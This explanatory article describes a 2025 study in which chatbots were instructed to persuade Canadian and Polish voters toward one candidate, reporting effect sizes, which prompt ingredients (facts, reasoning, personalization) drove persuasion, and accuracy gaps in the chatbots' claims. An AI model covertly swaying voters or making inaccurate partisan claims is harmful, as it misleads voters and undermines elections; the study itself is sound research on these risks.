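# Chatbot persuasion of voters in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections

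## The two elections and how the experiments were run

In the spring of 2025, a team of psychologists and political scientists tested whether one short conversation with an AI chatbot could change which candidate people preferred in the Canadian federal election or the Polish presidential election. The conversations did change preferences. On a 100-point scale, people who talked to a chatbot arguing for one candidate ended up about ten points away from people whose chatbot argued for the other. That gap was roughly three times the one the team had found in the United States the year before.

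*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues), published in Nature on 4 December 2025, reports both experiments, along with the American one and a smaller study of a ballot measure in Massachusetts. Hause Lin led the work, with Gordon Pennycook and David Rand as senior authors. The chatbots ran on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT.

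### The two contests

Canada held its federal election on 28 April 2025. Voters elect a member of parliament for their local district, and the leader of the party with the most seats normally becomes prime minister. The two leaders with a realistic chance were Mark Carney of the Liberals and Pierre Poilievre of the Conservatives. The Liberals won 169 of the 343 seats with 43.8% of the vote, and the Conservatives won 144 with 41.3%.

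Poland elects its president directly, with a run-off if nobody wins more than 50%. In the first round on 18 May, Rafał Trzaskowski, the mayor of Warsaw and candidate of the centrist Civic Coalition, took 31.4%, and Karol Nawrocki, a historian backed by the right-wing Law and Justice party, took 29.5%. Nawrocki won the run-off on 1 June by 50.9% to 49.1%.

### Two experiments that began as replies to referees

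The first manuscript the team sent to Nature did not cover Canada or Poland. It reported an experiment in which 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot about Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, and a smaller one, with 501 participants, on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelics. Nature has published the referees' reports and the authors' replies in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, so readers can easily trace how the later experiments came about.

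One anonymous referee listed a "U.S.-centric focus" among the paper's limits, and also thought it tested too few language models and relied on a single carefully written prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts). The same referee objected to how the manuscript explained the chatbots' success, because the team had only looked at which persuasive strategies were correlated with larger shifts. Testing whether facts persuade requires an experiment in which a random half of the chatbots can't use them.

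The researchers had instructed the chatbots to be respectful and fact-based. In a signed report dated 17 April 2025, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu of the University of Amsterdam, playing devil's advocate, suggested that finding the chatbots persuaded people politely and with facts might therefore show only that language models follow instructions.

The Canadian election was eleven days away on the day Nai and Vargiu signed. The team ran the Canadian experiment in the week before the vote and the Polish one in the two weeks before the first round, according to Science in Poland, a science news service. The haste may explain an oddity in the Canadian prompt, which still has the chatbot argue that one party leader is the better "presidential candidate". The team told the referees that it picked these countries because both had a prominent national election shortly after the journal's first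 decision and because members of the team knew them well (Pennycook and Lin for Canada, Gabriela Czarnek for Poland). Those are sensible reasons, but the two countries are not a representative sample of the world's democracies.

Most of the new features of the design respond to particular requests. A referee wanted more models, so the team randomly assigned participants to chatbots running on different ones. To meet the demand for causal tests, it wrote "knock-out" prompts, which forbid the chatbot from using one ingredient of persuasion but otherwise leave its task unchanged. To address the concern that the prompt was entirely responsible for the persuasion, it added a version in Poland without the advice on how to persuade.

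### One participant's path through the survey

Canadian participants first placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strong support for Carney) to 100 (strong support for Poilievre). This candidate preference was the study's main outcome. In Poland, 0 stood for Trzaskowski and 100 for Nawrocki. Participants then rated how likely they were to vote, again from 0 to 100, and said how they would vote if the election were held that day. Canadians chose the party they would vote for in their own riding, from a list that gave each leader's name in brackets. Polish participants named a first-round candidate and also said whom they would choose in a run-off between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki. The survey also asked about participants' backgrounds, including their trust in AI, everyday use of chatbots, interest in politics and religious belief.

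Next, the participant picks the policy issue that matters most to her vote. The Canadian list had 17 entries, including the economy, healthcare, gun policy and the candidates' leadership style. The Polish list had 18, including issues disputed in Poland such as judicial independence, the European Union and relations between church and state. She writes a few lines on why the issue matters, and a few more on where she thinks the two candidates stand on it and why she agrees or disagrees. Those lines become her opening message to the chatbot, so in most versions of the experiment it can use her concerns and objections from the start.

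The researchers randomly assigned which candidate the chatbot supported, which strategy it followed and which language model it ran on. The participant and the chatbot then exchanged messages over three rounds. In a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, *La réglementation des agents conversationnels d’IA au regard de la Loi électorale*, Lin put the length of a conversation at six to ten minutes. The chatbot wrote most of the text. In the first round Canadians typed about 24 words on average and Poles about 15, while the team's published sample replies run to more than a hundred words each. Afterwards participants answered the questions on candidate preference, likelihood of voting and vote choice a second time.

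Lin and colleagues told participants that they would be talking to an AI and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They called the AI "neutral and non-judgemental" and did not name the model. They disclosed only in the debriefing that they had instructed it to push one candidate, and they warned participants not to treat its messages as impartial advice. This script appears in the article's supplement under the American experiment. The researchers describe the Canadian procedure as similar and list no change to this part.

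Nature Asia (2025) reported instead in its press summary that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This is hard to reconcile with the script, which is the better evidence. Whether participants knew affects how well the results apply to a real campaign, because a voter who opens a party's chatbot usually knows which side it is on and can discount what it says. The team debriefed participants before election day, with the stated aim of not affecting their actual votes. As a result, every outcome in the study comes from participants' survey answers rather than recorded votes.

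### What the researchers asked of the chatbots

In the baseline condition, the chatbot was instructed to support a particular candidate and to be positive, respectful and fact-based, use compelling arguments and analogies, answer concerns, and begin by acknowledging the participant's views. The prompt also included the participant's intended vote, both ratings and chosen issue, so that the chatbot could tailor its messages. In another condition with the same data, one Polish chatbot complimented a participant on an 89-out-of-100 chance of voting. The baseline chatbot was also instructed to encourage participants who already favoured its candidate to vote, but not to try to change how likely the rival's supporters were to vote.

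The other conditions changed this recipe in one respect each, or nearly so.

| Condition | Where | Instruction to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Canada, Poland | Be respectful, fact-based and tailored to the participant |
| No-facts | Canada, Poland | Persuade without facts, evidence or reasoned argument; analogies and metaphors allowed |
| Non-personalized | Poland | Give generic arguments for a broad audience and do not adapt to the participant |
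| Non-specific | Poland | Argue for the candidate, with no advice on how to persuade |

In the no-facts condition, one Canadian chatbot compared Carney to a seasoned captain steering a ship through rough water, then to a gardener tending the economy, and cited nothing he had done. In the non-personalized condition, the chatbot did not receive the participant's ratings or written reasons. It opened with a general case for its candidate and was instructed to acknowledge each of the participant's messages briefly, then return to its own themes.

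Despite its name, the non-specific condition still gave the chatbot the participant's data and asked it to tailor its replies to that person. Its prompt left out the advice about tone, facts and metaphors. The condition tests whether the team's persuasion advice was needed, but it cannot show what a chatbot would do if it knew nothing about the participant.

The chatbots ran on GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models in Canada and on GPT and DeepSeek models in Poland. Lin and colleagues list the models in the supplement without version numbers. For the American experiment, they describe a chain of software agents in which the first decided whether a reply needed an internet search, the second ran the search and the third wrote the reply. The supplement has no such description for Canada or Poland. The conversations in Poland were in Polish, and the published samples are translations.

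### Who took part

In Canada, 1,694 people completed the opening questions and 1,530 finished the study, spread over twelve groups (two candidates, two strategies, three models) of 113 to 140. In Poland, 2,380 people started and 2,118 finished, spread over sixteen groups (two candidates, four strategies, two models) of 116 to 157. These groups are small for comparing one model with another. The main comparisons use much larger groups because they pool across models. 766 Canadians and 523 Poles talked to a baseline chatbot.

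Roughly one participant in ten dropped out in each country. Dropouts would bias the comparison if, say, Poilievre's supporters quit whenever they met a pro-Carney chatbot, because the people left in that group would be friendlier to Carney even if the chatbot had persuaded no one. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout rates between conditions. Different kinds of people could still have dropped out of each condition at the same rate, so the team also compared the groups of finishers on everything it had measured beforehand. By the usual standard, two groups should differ by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

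In Canada, the groups passed the balance check on 21 of 22 characteristics and narrowly missed on gender, with a difference of 0.12. In Poland, the groups assigned to the pro-Trzaskowski and pro-Nawrocki chatbots were almost identical, with no difference above 0.06. The four Polish strategy groups matched less well, differing by 0.11 in prior candidate preference and in political interest, and by 0.16 in likelihood of voting. The analysis adjusts for prior preference when measuring candidate preference and for prior likelihood of voting when measuring turnout, so neither imbalance should affect the results much. Still, small differences between strategies in Poland should be read with a little more caution than the contrast between the two candidates.

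Both samples leaned towards the more liberal candidate. Before the conversation, 938 Canadians preferred Carney and 592 preferred Poilievre (61% to 39%). The official Canadian vote is a poor benchmark for this split because supporters of smaller parties also had to place themselves between the two leaders. The comparison is fairer in Poland, where 1,192 participants preferred Trzaskowski and 926 preferred Nawrocki (56% to 44%), but Nawrocki won the election a few weeks later.

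Random assignment keeps the comparison between chatbots fair however the sample leans, but it does not make the participants typical of the electorate. A referee noted in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than everyone else. The authors conceded that people who join survey panels and choose studies involving AI may show larger effects. Average trust in AI also differed between the two samples, at 42 out of 100 in Canada and 58 in Poland.

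### Two ways of measuring a shift

The team preregistered candidate preference as its single primary outcome, fixing the choice in a public plan before collecting the data. Nai and Vargiu had reservations about the scale because it forces a contrast between two people, and a score of 50 could mean equal liking, equal dislike or indifference. The team replied that it wanted the cleanest measure of a contest between two chatbots, and that vote choice, where participants could name someone else or nobody, also shifted.

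No participant in any version talked to a neutral chatbot. (The Massachusetts study did have a control group, whose chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs.) This leaves two ways to express a shift, which give quite different numbers. For example, two Canadians might both start at 40, leaning slightly towards Carney. One talks to the pro-Carney chatbot and ends at 35, and the other talks to the pro-Poilievre chatbot and ends at 46. The before-to-after changes are five points towards Carney and six points towards Poilievre. The treatment effect is the difference between their final scores, 46 minus 35, or eleven points.

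With real participants, who start from different places, the team estimates the treatment effect by regression. Leaving out the terms for strategy and for interactions, the model is

$$\text{preference after} = a + b \times \text{chatbot} + c \times \text{preference before}$$

where "chatbot" is 0 for Carney's and 1 for Poilievre's. The coefficient *b* is the treatment effect, the gap between the two groups once prior preference has been taken into account.

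The treatment effect is more reliable than the before-to-after changes. Suppose that writing about the candidates had by itself moved both imaginary Canadians two points towards Carney. The chatbots would then have contributed three and eight points, rather than the five and six points measured before to after. The treatment effect would remain eleven points, because the writing moved both people equally. Before-to-after changes are still useful for seeing who moved, especially whether the movement came from opposed voters, the participants who initially preferred the candidate the chatbot argued against.

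The treatment effect combines the effects of two chatbots that tried to persuade people in opposite directions. Most studies of political advertising measure the effect of persuasion in only one direction, by comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who did not. A fair comparison with those studies would therefore use a figure closer to half the treatment effect.

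## How far preferences and voting intentions moved

In Canada, participants who talked to the pro-Poilievre chatbot in the baseline condition finished 10.05 points closer to Poilievre than those who talked to the pro-Carney one, with prior preference adjusted for (95% CI 7.52 to 12.57). The Polish effect was almost identical at 9.94 points (95% CI 6.68 to 13.20), with a wider interval partly because fewer Poles were in the baseline condition. Both figures come from the preregistered test of the main outcome. After a referee worried that testing so many outcomes would produce false positives, Lin and colleagues added a correction for the number of tests, and both effects remained significant by a wide margin.

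In the same regressions, a Canadian with an average starting score, about 39, finished near 34 after talking to the pro-Carney chatbot and near 44 after talking to the pro-Poilievre one. The average Pole started at about 43 and finished near 38 or 48, depending on the chatbot. All of these scores are below 50, so the average participant still leaned towards Carney or Trzaskowski after talking to either chatbot.

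### Two pushes of about five points

The before-to-after changes in the baseline condition were 4.55 points towards Carney, 5.15 towards Poilievre, 5.24 towards Trzaskowski and 5.17 towards Nawrocki. Each pair adds up to only roughly the treatment effect (9.7 in Canada, 10.4 in Poland) because the regression adjusts for small differences in where the two groups started.

Because there was no neutral chatbot for comparison, a general drift towards one candidate could have made one chatbot's effect look larger and the other's look smaller. The two effects were nearly equal, so there is no sign of a large drift, unless one chatbot was less persuasive and the drift happened to make up the difference.

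These averages combine supporters with opposed voters, who moved further in both countries. One reason is that supporters had less room to move on the scale. A Canadian who starts at 4 can move at most four points towards Carney, but 96 towards Poilievre. The team wrote in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that most participants who already favoured the chatbot's candidate were at or very near the end of the scale. Nai and Vargiu had suggested leaving out people who had no room to move. The team instead reported supporters and opposed voters separately. The scale still limits how far supporters can move, so this approach probably understates how persuasive the chatbots were overall.

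Regression to the mean is another likely reason. Answers vary partly by chance, so someone who clicks 100 may click 96 a few minutes later without having changed their mind. People who start near an end of the scale therefore tend to move towards the middle. This movement can look like persuasion among opposed voters and lost support among supporters, so before-to-after changes exaggerate the difference between the two groups by an unknown amount.

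The treatment effect avoids this problem, but it can't separate opposed voters from supporters. A Carney supporter counts as opposed when she talks to the pro-Poilievre chatbot and as a supporter when she talks to the pro-Carney one, so the treatment effect among Carney's supporters combines a large movement with a small one. The same is true of Poilievre's supporters. As one would expect, the treatment effect did not vary significantly with prior preference in either country.

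### Which "ten points"?

At least three results from these experiments round to ten, and accounts of the study do not always specify which one they report.

The treatment effect is a ten-point gap between two groups on the preference scale. The change among opposed voters is measured on the same scale, but from before to after a conversation with one chatbot. This change must be larger than the five-point average, since supporters moved less. If supporters did not move at all, and the baseline groups had the same mix of supporters as the full samples, opposed voters would have had to move roughly 12 points towards Carney, 8 towards Poilievre, 12 towards Trzaskowski and 9 towards Nawrocki to produce the average pushes above. These numbers would be lower if supporters moved a little towards the chatbot's candidate.

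The change in vote choice is measured in percentage points and counts people who name a different candidate. A ten-point change on the preference scale could mean that everyone moved by ten points or that a few people moved a long way, while a change of ten percentage points in vote choice means that one more person in ten named the candidate. According to the authors' replies to referees, this change was roughly ten percentage points among people who had initially planned to vote for the other side.

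Press accounts usually reported the shift among voters who initially opposed the candidate the chatbot promoted. For instance, 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* gave the American result as a 3.9-point move towards Harris among likely Trump voters. A ten-point figure for Canada or Poland is comparable with that result only if it also describes opposed voters. Comparing it with the American treatment effect of 2.9 points would mix two measures.

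In *Governing AI Persuasion*, the English version of the Mila brief, Lin used vote choice instead. He wrote that 1 in 11 Canadians who talked to a pro-Carney chatbot switched to Carney and 1 in 13 who talked to a pro-Poilievre chatbot switched to Poilievre, and called these shifts of "approximately 10 percentage points". The fractions are 9.1% and 7.7%. Lin did not say which voters they are based on, and they don't match the average gains in the article's supplement, which were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. The fractions may leave out people who already planned to vote for the candidate. If so, the brief's opening claim that "at least 1 in 13 voters" switched is too broad.

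### Vote choice

One referee pointed out that a person who moves from 100 to 98 on the preference scale would still vote the same way, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. The team answered with the results for vote choice.

The table shows the share of baseline participants who named each candidate after the conversation, adjusted for what they had said before it.

| Question | Candidate | After the rival's chatbot | After the candidate's own chatbot | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
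|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Carney | 44.9% | 53.4% | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) |
| Canada | Poilievre | 26.0% | 35.8% | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland, first round | Trzaskowski | 30.5% | 40.0% | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Poland, first round | Nawrocki | 13.4% | 19.6% | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |
| Poland, run-off | Trzaskowski | 46.0% | 57.3% | 11.4 (6.5 to 16.2) |
| Poland, run-off | Nawrocki | 27.3% | 40.5% | 13.3 (8.1 to 18.4) |

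Answers to the run-off question moved more than answers to the first-round question, especially for Nawrocki, whose gap doubled. The share of participants who named one of the two leading candidates suggests why. On the first-round question, about half named neither, and many of them could come to prefer Nawrocki to Trzaskowski and still vote for their own favourite. When the choice was between those two alone, about 85% named one of them, so a change in preference between them was much more likely to change an answer. In one published sample conversation, the participant was apparently drawn to Grzegorz Braun, a far-right candidate. The chatbot conceded that Braun might say similar things about immigration, but argued that only Nawrocki had the backing to act. A participant who partly accepted that argument would have a reason to pick Nawrocki in a run-off, but not necessarily in the first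 round.

The run-off figures deserve slightly less confidence than the others. Lin and colleagues call that analysis exploratory in the supplement's text but preregistered in the tables. They also did not test whether the two questions gave different results, and the intervals overlap.

Like the treatment effect, each gap in the table combines the effects of two chatbots pushing in opposite directions. In the Canadian baseline condition, the pro-Poilievre chatbot alone raised his share of stated votes by 7.2 points. The pro-Carney figure, 5.0 points, is an average over the baseline and no-facts conditions. These single-chatbot figures should be compared with the 0.5 to 2 points that Lin gives for traditional television and digital advertising. They are still several times larger than most of that range, but the brief's ten-point figure overstates the contrast.

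In Canada, the gains in vote choice also came from a wider group than the preference results suggest. Neither the rise in Carney's vote nor the rise in Poilievre's differed significantly between people who had preferred Carney to Poilievre and people who had preferred Poilievre. This seems to conflict with the study's estimate of ten points among people who had planned to vote for the other side, though the two analyses may have grouped participants differently. One plausible explanation for the wider gains is that some people who preferred Carney to Poilievre had planned to vote for a smaller party. They had little room to move on the preference scale but could still switch to the Liberals.

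Participants also rated their warmth towards each side separately, so a rise for one did not require a fall for the other, as it did when they had to choose between two people. Canadians who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot ended 2.2 points warmer towards the Liberals than those who talked to the pro-Poilievre chatbot, who ended 3.9 points warmer towards the Conservatives than the first group. In Poland, where participants rated each candidate's voters, the gaps were 5.1 points for Trzaskowski's voters and 4.5 for Nawrocki's. So the chatbots changed more than a relative ranking. The smaller Canadian gaps may mean that the two-leader scale magnified the shift somewhat, or just that a few minutes of argument about a leader has less effect on feelings about his party.

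### Likelihood of voting

The chatbots mostly did not make their own candidate's supporters more likely to vote. In Canada, Carney supporters who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot rated their chance of voting 0.5 points higher than Carney supporters who talked to the pro-Poilievre one (95% interval −1.7 to 2.7). The corresponding difference among Poilievre supporters was 1.6 points (−0.9 to 4.0). These ratings had little room to rise, because the median Carney supporter had already put their chance of voting at 100 and the median Poilievre supporter at 99.

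The supplement also divides supporters by how likely they said they were to vote before the conversation. Among Carney supporters who talked to his chatbot, the stated likelihood of voting rose by 5.4 points for those who started below 100 and fell by 1.2 for those who started at 100. Lin and colleagues attribute a similar fall in Poland to regression to the mean, since people at 100 can only go down. Regression to the mean would also produce some of the rise, because some people who gave an unusually low answer the first time will give a higher one the second time whatever a chatbot tells them. The 5.4-point rise is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot mobilised anyone.

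The exception was Trzaskowski supporters in the baseline condition, where those who talked to his chatbot rated their chance of voting 4.4 points higher than those who talked to Nawrocki's (1.0 to 7.8). Regression to the mean can't explain this difference, because the groups were randomly assigned. But Nawrocki's chatbot had no such effect on his own supporters (−2.0 points, −6.1 to 2.0), and the gain among Trzaskowski supporters nearly disappeared in the other three versions of the Polish chatbot, which were also instructed to encourage them to vote. One positive result in four baseline comparisons is weak evidence that chatbots raise turnout.

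### Differences between participants

The team used a causal forest to look for people who were easier or harder to persuade. This machine-learning method repeatedly divides participants by their characteristics, searching for groups in which the treatment effect differs. It then estimates the effects on participants it did not use in the search, which guards against mistaking noise for real differences. The team included 19 characteristics in Canada and 18 in Poland, among them age, education, ideology and warmth towards each side.

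In Canada, trust in AI mattered most, and people with more of it moved further. Age mattered most in Poland, where older participants moved less. The researchers told the referees that, across their experiments, people more involved in politics moved less, but the chatbots still had significant effects on the highly involved and on people with little trust in AI. They found no evidence that gender, education or race made a difference.

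Regular chatbot use did not clearly affect how far people moved either. Canadians who used chatbots regularly seemed to move a little more, but the difference could have been due to chance, and in Poland it was close to zero. This is some evidence against the idea that the chatbots persuaded only enthusiasts.

All of these analyses are exploratory. Trust in AI and youth were not randomly assigned, so either may reflect some other characteristic. Trust is also a poor predictor of differences between countries, because the Polish sample trusted AI considerably more than the Canadian one but the treatment effects were the same size.

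### Answers given minutes after a conversation

Because participants were randomly assigned, the chatbots almost certainly caused the difference in their second answers. It is less clear how much of that difference came from participants changing their minds.

Some participants may have changed their answers out of politeness, or because they guessed that the researchers hoped to see a change. Comparing two opposing chatbots does not remove this problem, because each group would shift in its own chatbot's direction and widen the gap. But politeness alone would not easily explain why answers shifted less when the chatbots had to argue without facts. People who remember their first answer may also repeat it to look consistent, which would make the measured shift smaller.

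Participants also gave their second answer right after the conversation, before anyone had replied to the chatbot's case. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary Nature published with the article, point out that real campaigns contain many competing messages and that voters can avoid or ignore a source. The Canadian and Polish participants still had the debriefing and days or weeks of campaigning ahead of them. Lin and colleagues report a follow-up survey only for the American experiment, so it is unknown how much of the Canadian and Polish shifts lasted until election day.

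## Which features of the conversations mattered

In the baseline condition, the chatbots cited facts, answered objections, stayed polite and talked about the issue the participant cared about most. The ten-point treatment effect does not show which of these mattered. In the American experiment, the team had only the correlations that the referee objected to, based on two language models' ratings of every conversation for 27 persuasive strategies. Such correlations can mislead because a participant who is open to persuasion may write more, which gives the chatbot more to respond to. A responsive style would then look effective even if it had no effect.

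The knock-out prompts in Canada and Poland avoid this problem, because the team assigned them at random. To measure how much smaller they made the treatment effect, the regression needs two more terms:

$$\text{preference after} = a + b \times \text{chatbot} + d \times \text{strategy} + e \times (\text{chatbot} \times \text{strategy}) + c \times \text{preference before}$$

"Strategy" is 0 in the baseline condition and 1 in, for example, the no-facts condition. The treatment effect is then *b* with facts and *b* + *e* without them, so *e* measures the net loss, since a chatbot that can't cite facts fills its messages with something else. The full model also lets the effect of prior preference differ between groups.

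### Facts

Taking facts away cost the chatbots more than half their effect.

| | Baseline effect | Loss without facts (95% interval) | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10.05 | 5.88 (2.46 to 9.31) | 10.05 − 5.88 = 4.17 |
| Poland | 9.94 | 7.74 (3.71 to 11.77) | 9.94 − 7.74 = 2.20 |

Lin and colleagues' standard errors give intervals of roughly 1.9 to 6.5 for the remaining effect in Canada and −0.2 to 4.6 in Poland. Even without using facts, the chatbots therefore still persuaded people in Canada, but they may not have in Poland.

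Without facts, the average before-to-after change fell from about five points for each chatbot in the baseline condition to 2.01 for the pro-Carney chatbot, 2.51 for the pro-Poilievre one, 1.90 for the pro-Trzaskowski one and 0.40 for the pro-Nawrocki one. The gap in vote choice between the two chatbots also shrank for both candidates in Canada and for both in each round in Poland, but only the drop for Poilievre, from 9.8 to 2.9 percentage points, remained significant after the correction for multiple tests.

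Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski (95% interval 0.9 to 5.7) after talking to a pro-Nawrocki chatbot that avoided facts. Lin and colleagues write that the chatbot "caused Nawrocki supporters to prefer Trzaskowski", which is too strong, because a supporter who moves from 90 to 87 still prefers Nawrocki. Some of the movement may be regression to the mean. A vague case for a candidate may well irritate people who already have better reasons to support him, but it is hard to tell how much of the 3.3 points came from irritation.

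The team takes the no-facts results as evidence against theories of politically motivated reasoning, which hold that people dismiss facts that threaten their political side. If those theories were right, facts would do little to win over opposed voters. Yet opposed voters moved furthest in these experiments, and the chatbots were much less persuasive without facts. This is good evidence against the strong form of the theory, but it does not rule out a weaker form in which people accept unwelcome facts and give them too little weight.

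### What the no-facts prompt took away

All of this depends on whether the no-facts prompt removed little besides facts, which an anonymous referee doubted. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the referee pointed out that the prompt also banned rationality and critical thinking, and called it "extremely lobotomizing". The prompt also seemed to contradict itself, since the chatbot was supposed to focus on the candidate's qualifications without mentioning specific facts about them. The referee wondered whether the chatbot would respond "in random words" and asked to see some real output.

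The authors replied that they had meant to suppress all persuasion that relies on reasoning. They had modelled the prompt on an earlier study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, in which a chatbot that normally talked people out of conspiracy theories became ineffective when it could not use evidence. The authors also compared the strategies that chatbots used in each condition. The no-facts chatbots almost never cited evidence, and they did much less to anticipate objections or prompt reflection. They told more stories, built more rapport and tried harder to stir enthusiasm.

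The sample chatbot output is coherent but empty. One chatbot compared Carney to a ship's captain, and another praised Poilievre's "commitment to making life more affordable" without naming a policy.

The no-facts conversations probably still contained some factual claims. The supplement's accuracy analysis for Canada uses 2,978 scores from baseline conversations and 1,497 from no-facts conversations, although the two groups of participants were almost the same size. If the missing scores belong to messages with nothing to check, about half of the no-facts messages still contained a claim the fact-checking model could assess.

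Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) raise a different concern in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at the task in general. The Polish experiment partly tests this. Chatbots given the non-personalized prompt lost little of their effect, even though that prompt also contained an emphatic prohibition in capital letters and a notice that the chatbot was part of a research study. An awkward prohibition alone therefore doesn't explain the losses from forbidding facts. But the non-personalized prompt left the chatbot free to reason, so this result doesn't show what a ban on reasoning does.

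The no-facts prompt removed the chatbot's reasoning and its replies to objections along with the facts, so the experiments show only that the three together accounted for most of the effect. Isolating the effect of facts would have required another condition in which the chatbot could argue from principles and answer objections but could not cite anything specific about the candidates.

### Personalization and persuasion advice

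Two further changes, tested only in Poland, had much smaller estimated effects. Compared with the baseline condition, the treatment effect was 1.58 points lower in the non-personalized condition (8.36 points) and 1.82 points lower in the non-specific condition (8.12 points), where the chatbot received no advice on how to persuade. Neither reduction was statistically significant.

The estimates are imprecise, though. The interval for personalization runs from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 2.9, and the one for persuasion advice from a loss of 6.3 to a gain of 2.7. With groups of this size, a loss had to be about 6.4 points, nearly two-thirds of the baseline effect, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Personalization could easily have contributed a quarter of the effect without the team detecting it.

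In Poland, facts and reasoning very likely mattered more than personalization. Removing facts reduced the chatbots' persuasive effect by about 6.2 points more than removing personalization did, with an interval of roughly 2.3 to 10.0 points based on the published standard errors.

This goes against a large body of research that recommends fitting a message to its audience. It also goes against the team's American results, where chatbots that responded more closely to a participant's concerns tended to produce larger shifts. The team suggests that personalization may matter more in American elections, or that the American correlation was not causal. The Polish chatbots did follow the instruction. They personalized much less, showed less empathy, and used fewer stories and hypothetical examples.

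In the same regression, the loss from removing personalization was larger among participants who leaned further towards Nawrocki (95% interval for the interaction 0.1 to 9.2). The estimated loss was about 6 points for someone one standard deviation closer to Nawrocki than average, compared with an estimated gain of about 3 points for someone equally far towards Trzaskowski. The interval only just excludes zero, and the team stated no reason to expect this pattern, so it should be tested in another experiment.

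In the non-specific condition, where the chatbots were not given the advice, they used nearly the same mix of strategies but told fewer stories. This also answers Nai and Vargiu's point that the chatbots may only have been following instructions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are related to the chatbots, rated the strategies, but the similarity is still strong evidence that such models use fact-based, courteous argument by default when asked to persuade a voter.

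The reported Bayes factor for this condition was 23.8 in favour of no difference from the baseline, which means that the data were about 24 times more probable if persuasion advice made no difference than if it made some difference. This apparently strong evidence is hard to reconcile with an interval that includes a loss of six points.

The explanation lies in what "some difference" means. The reported number matches a standard approximation,

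$$\sqrt{n}\; e^{-z^2/2} = \sqrt{1061} \times e^{-0.314} \approx 23.8$$

where *n* is the number of participants in the two conditions and *z* is the estimated loss divided by its standard error (0.79). This approximation compares "no difference" with a hypothesis that allows for enormous differences, typically tens of points, when the whole baseline effect was only ten. Almost any modest result would favour "no difference" in that contest. If the alternative instead expected differences of around five points, the Bayes factor would be just under 2, which is weak evidence. The non-specific result shows that the team's advice was not essential, but not that it was useless.

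### Asking for more facts

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether asking a chatbot for more facts, rather than taking them away, makes it more persuasive. Their study, published in Science in December 2025, included nearly 77,000 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The most effective of the eight persuasive strategies they compared was an instruction to persuade with information. Chen and colleagues report that it beat a plain request to persuade by 2.26 percentage points.

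Chen and colleagues then tested the same information prompt on newer models in two American experiments with 19,145 participants, on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. They found no overall advantage from the prompt. In the first experiment, it reduced GPT-4.1's effect on support for the chatbot's position from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. In the second, it reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0. Claude and Grok were slightly more persuasive with the prompt, by less than one point in the first experiment and about three in the second. These gains are small compared with their standard errors, although the paper presents them as real. The evidence for GPT-4.1's drop is much stronger.

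The finding from Chen and colleagues fits fairly well with the Canadian and Polish results, although they describe it as a contrast. The non-specific condition in Poland showed that a chatbot uses plenty of facts without being told to. A prompt that asks for more may therefore add little, or leave less room for other things that work, while a ban on facts removes something the chatbot was relying on. Among the conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed, those with more explicit sources and numbers did not produce larger shifts. That analysis is only correlational, but it also suggests that further evidence can eventually stop helping.

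### Language models

The team found no significant differences between language models in either country. The table shows treatment effects in the baseline condition. The intervals in the third column are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Country | Model | Treatment effect (95% interval) | Difference from GPT (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | GPT | 11.0 (6.7 to 15.3) | – |
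| Canada | DeepSeek | 10.6 (5.8 to 15.4) | −0.4 (−6.8 to 6.0) |
| Canada | Llama | 8.6 (4.3 to 12.9) | −2.4 (−8.5 to 3.7) |
| Poland | GPT | 7.6 (3.1 to 12.0) | – |
| Poland | DeepSeek | 11.3 (7.0 to 15.6) | 3.7 (−2.5 to 10.0) |

Every model persuaded people, so the main result does not depend on one company's product. DeepSeek's effect in Poland was 50% larger than GPT's, but the experiment was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

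Larger studies have found differences between models. According to Vargiu and Nai, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose by about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's computing power. Training a model specifically to persuade had a larger effect, making it up to 50% more effective. In the minimum-wage conversations of Chen and colleagues' second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 16.7 percentage points and Grok 4 by 10.7. Differences of that relative size could easily have gone unnoticed in Canada and Poland.

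Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with a real campaign video in the same survey. On immigration, the video shifted support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots shifted it by 20.3 on average, about 1.5 times as much. This advantage is much smaller than the one found by comparing chatbot results from a survey with estimates of advertising's effect in real campaigns.

### Accuracy

Chatbots can persuade people with false claims as well as true ones, so the team used a web-searching language model from Perplexity to rate the accuracy of the chatbots' claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Baseline messages averaged about 81 in Canada and 79 in Poland.

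In all three countries, the chatbot for the right-leaning candidate scored lower. The gap in the baseline condition was 2.2 points in Canada across the three models (2.9 for GPT alone), 6.3 points in Poland and 22.5 points in the United States. The team then had 12 other models write opening replies to 400 of the American participants, and every model's pro-Trump replies scored lower than its pro-Harris ones.

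A lower score may reflect not only false claims but also missing context or praise that the fact-checking model rated as unconvincing. One pro-Harris message scored 25 because it wrongly credited her with supporting Medicare for All, a position she had dropped. A message praising Trump's economic record also scored 25, partly for ignoring growth that had begun under Obama, and a message praising Harris's transparency scored 0, largely because it was subjective and one-sided.

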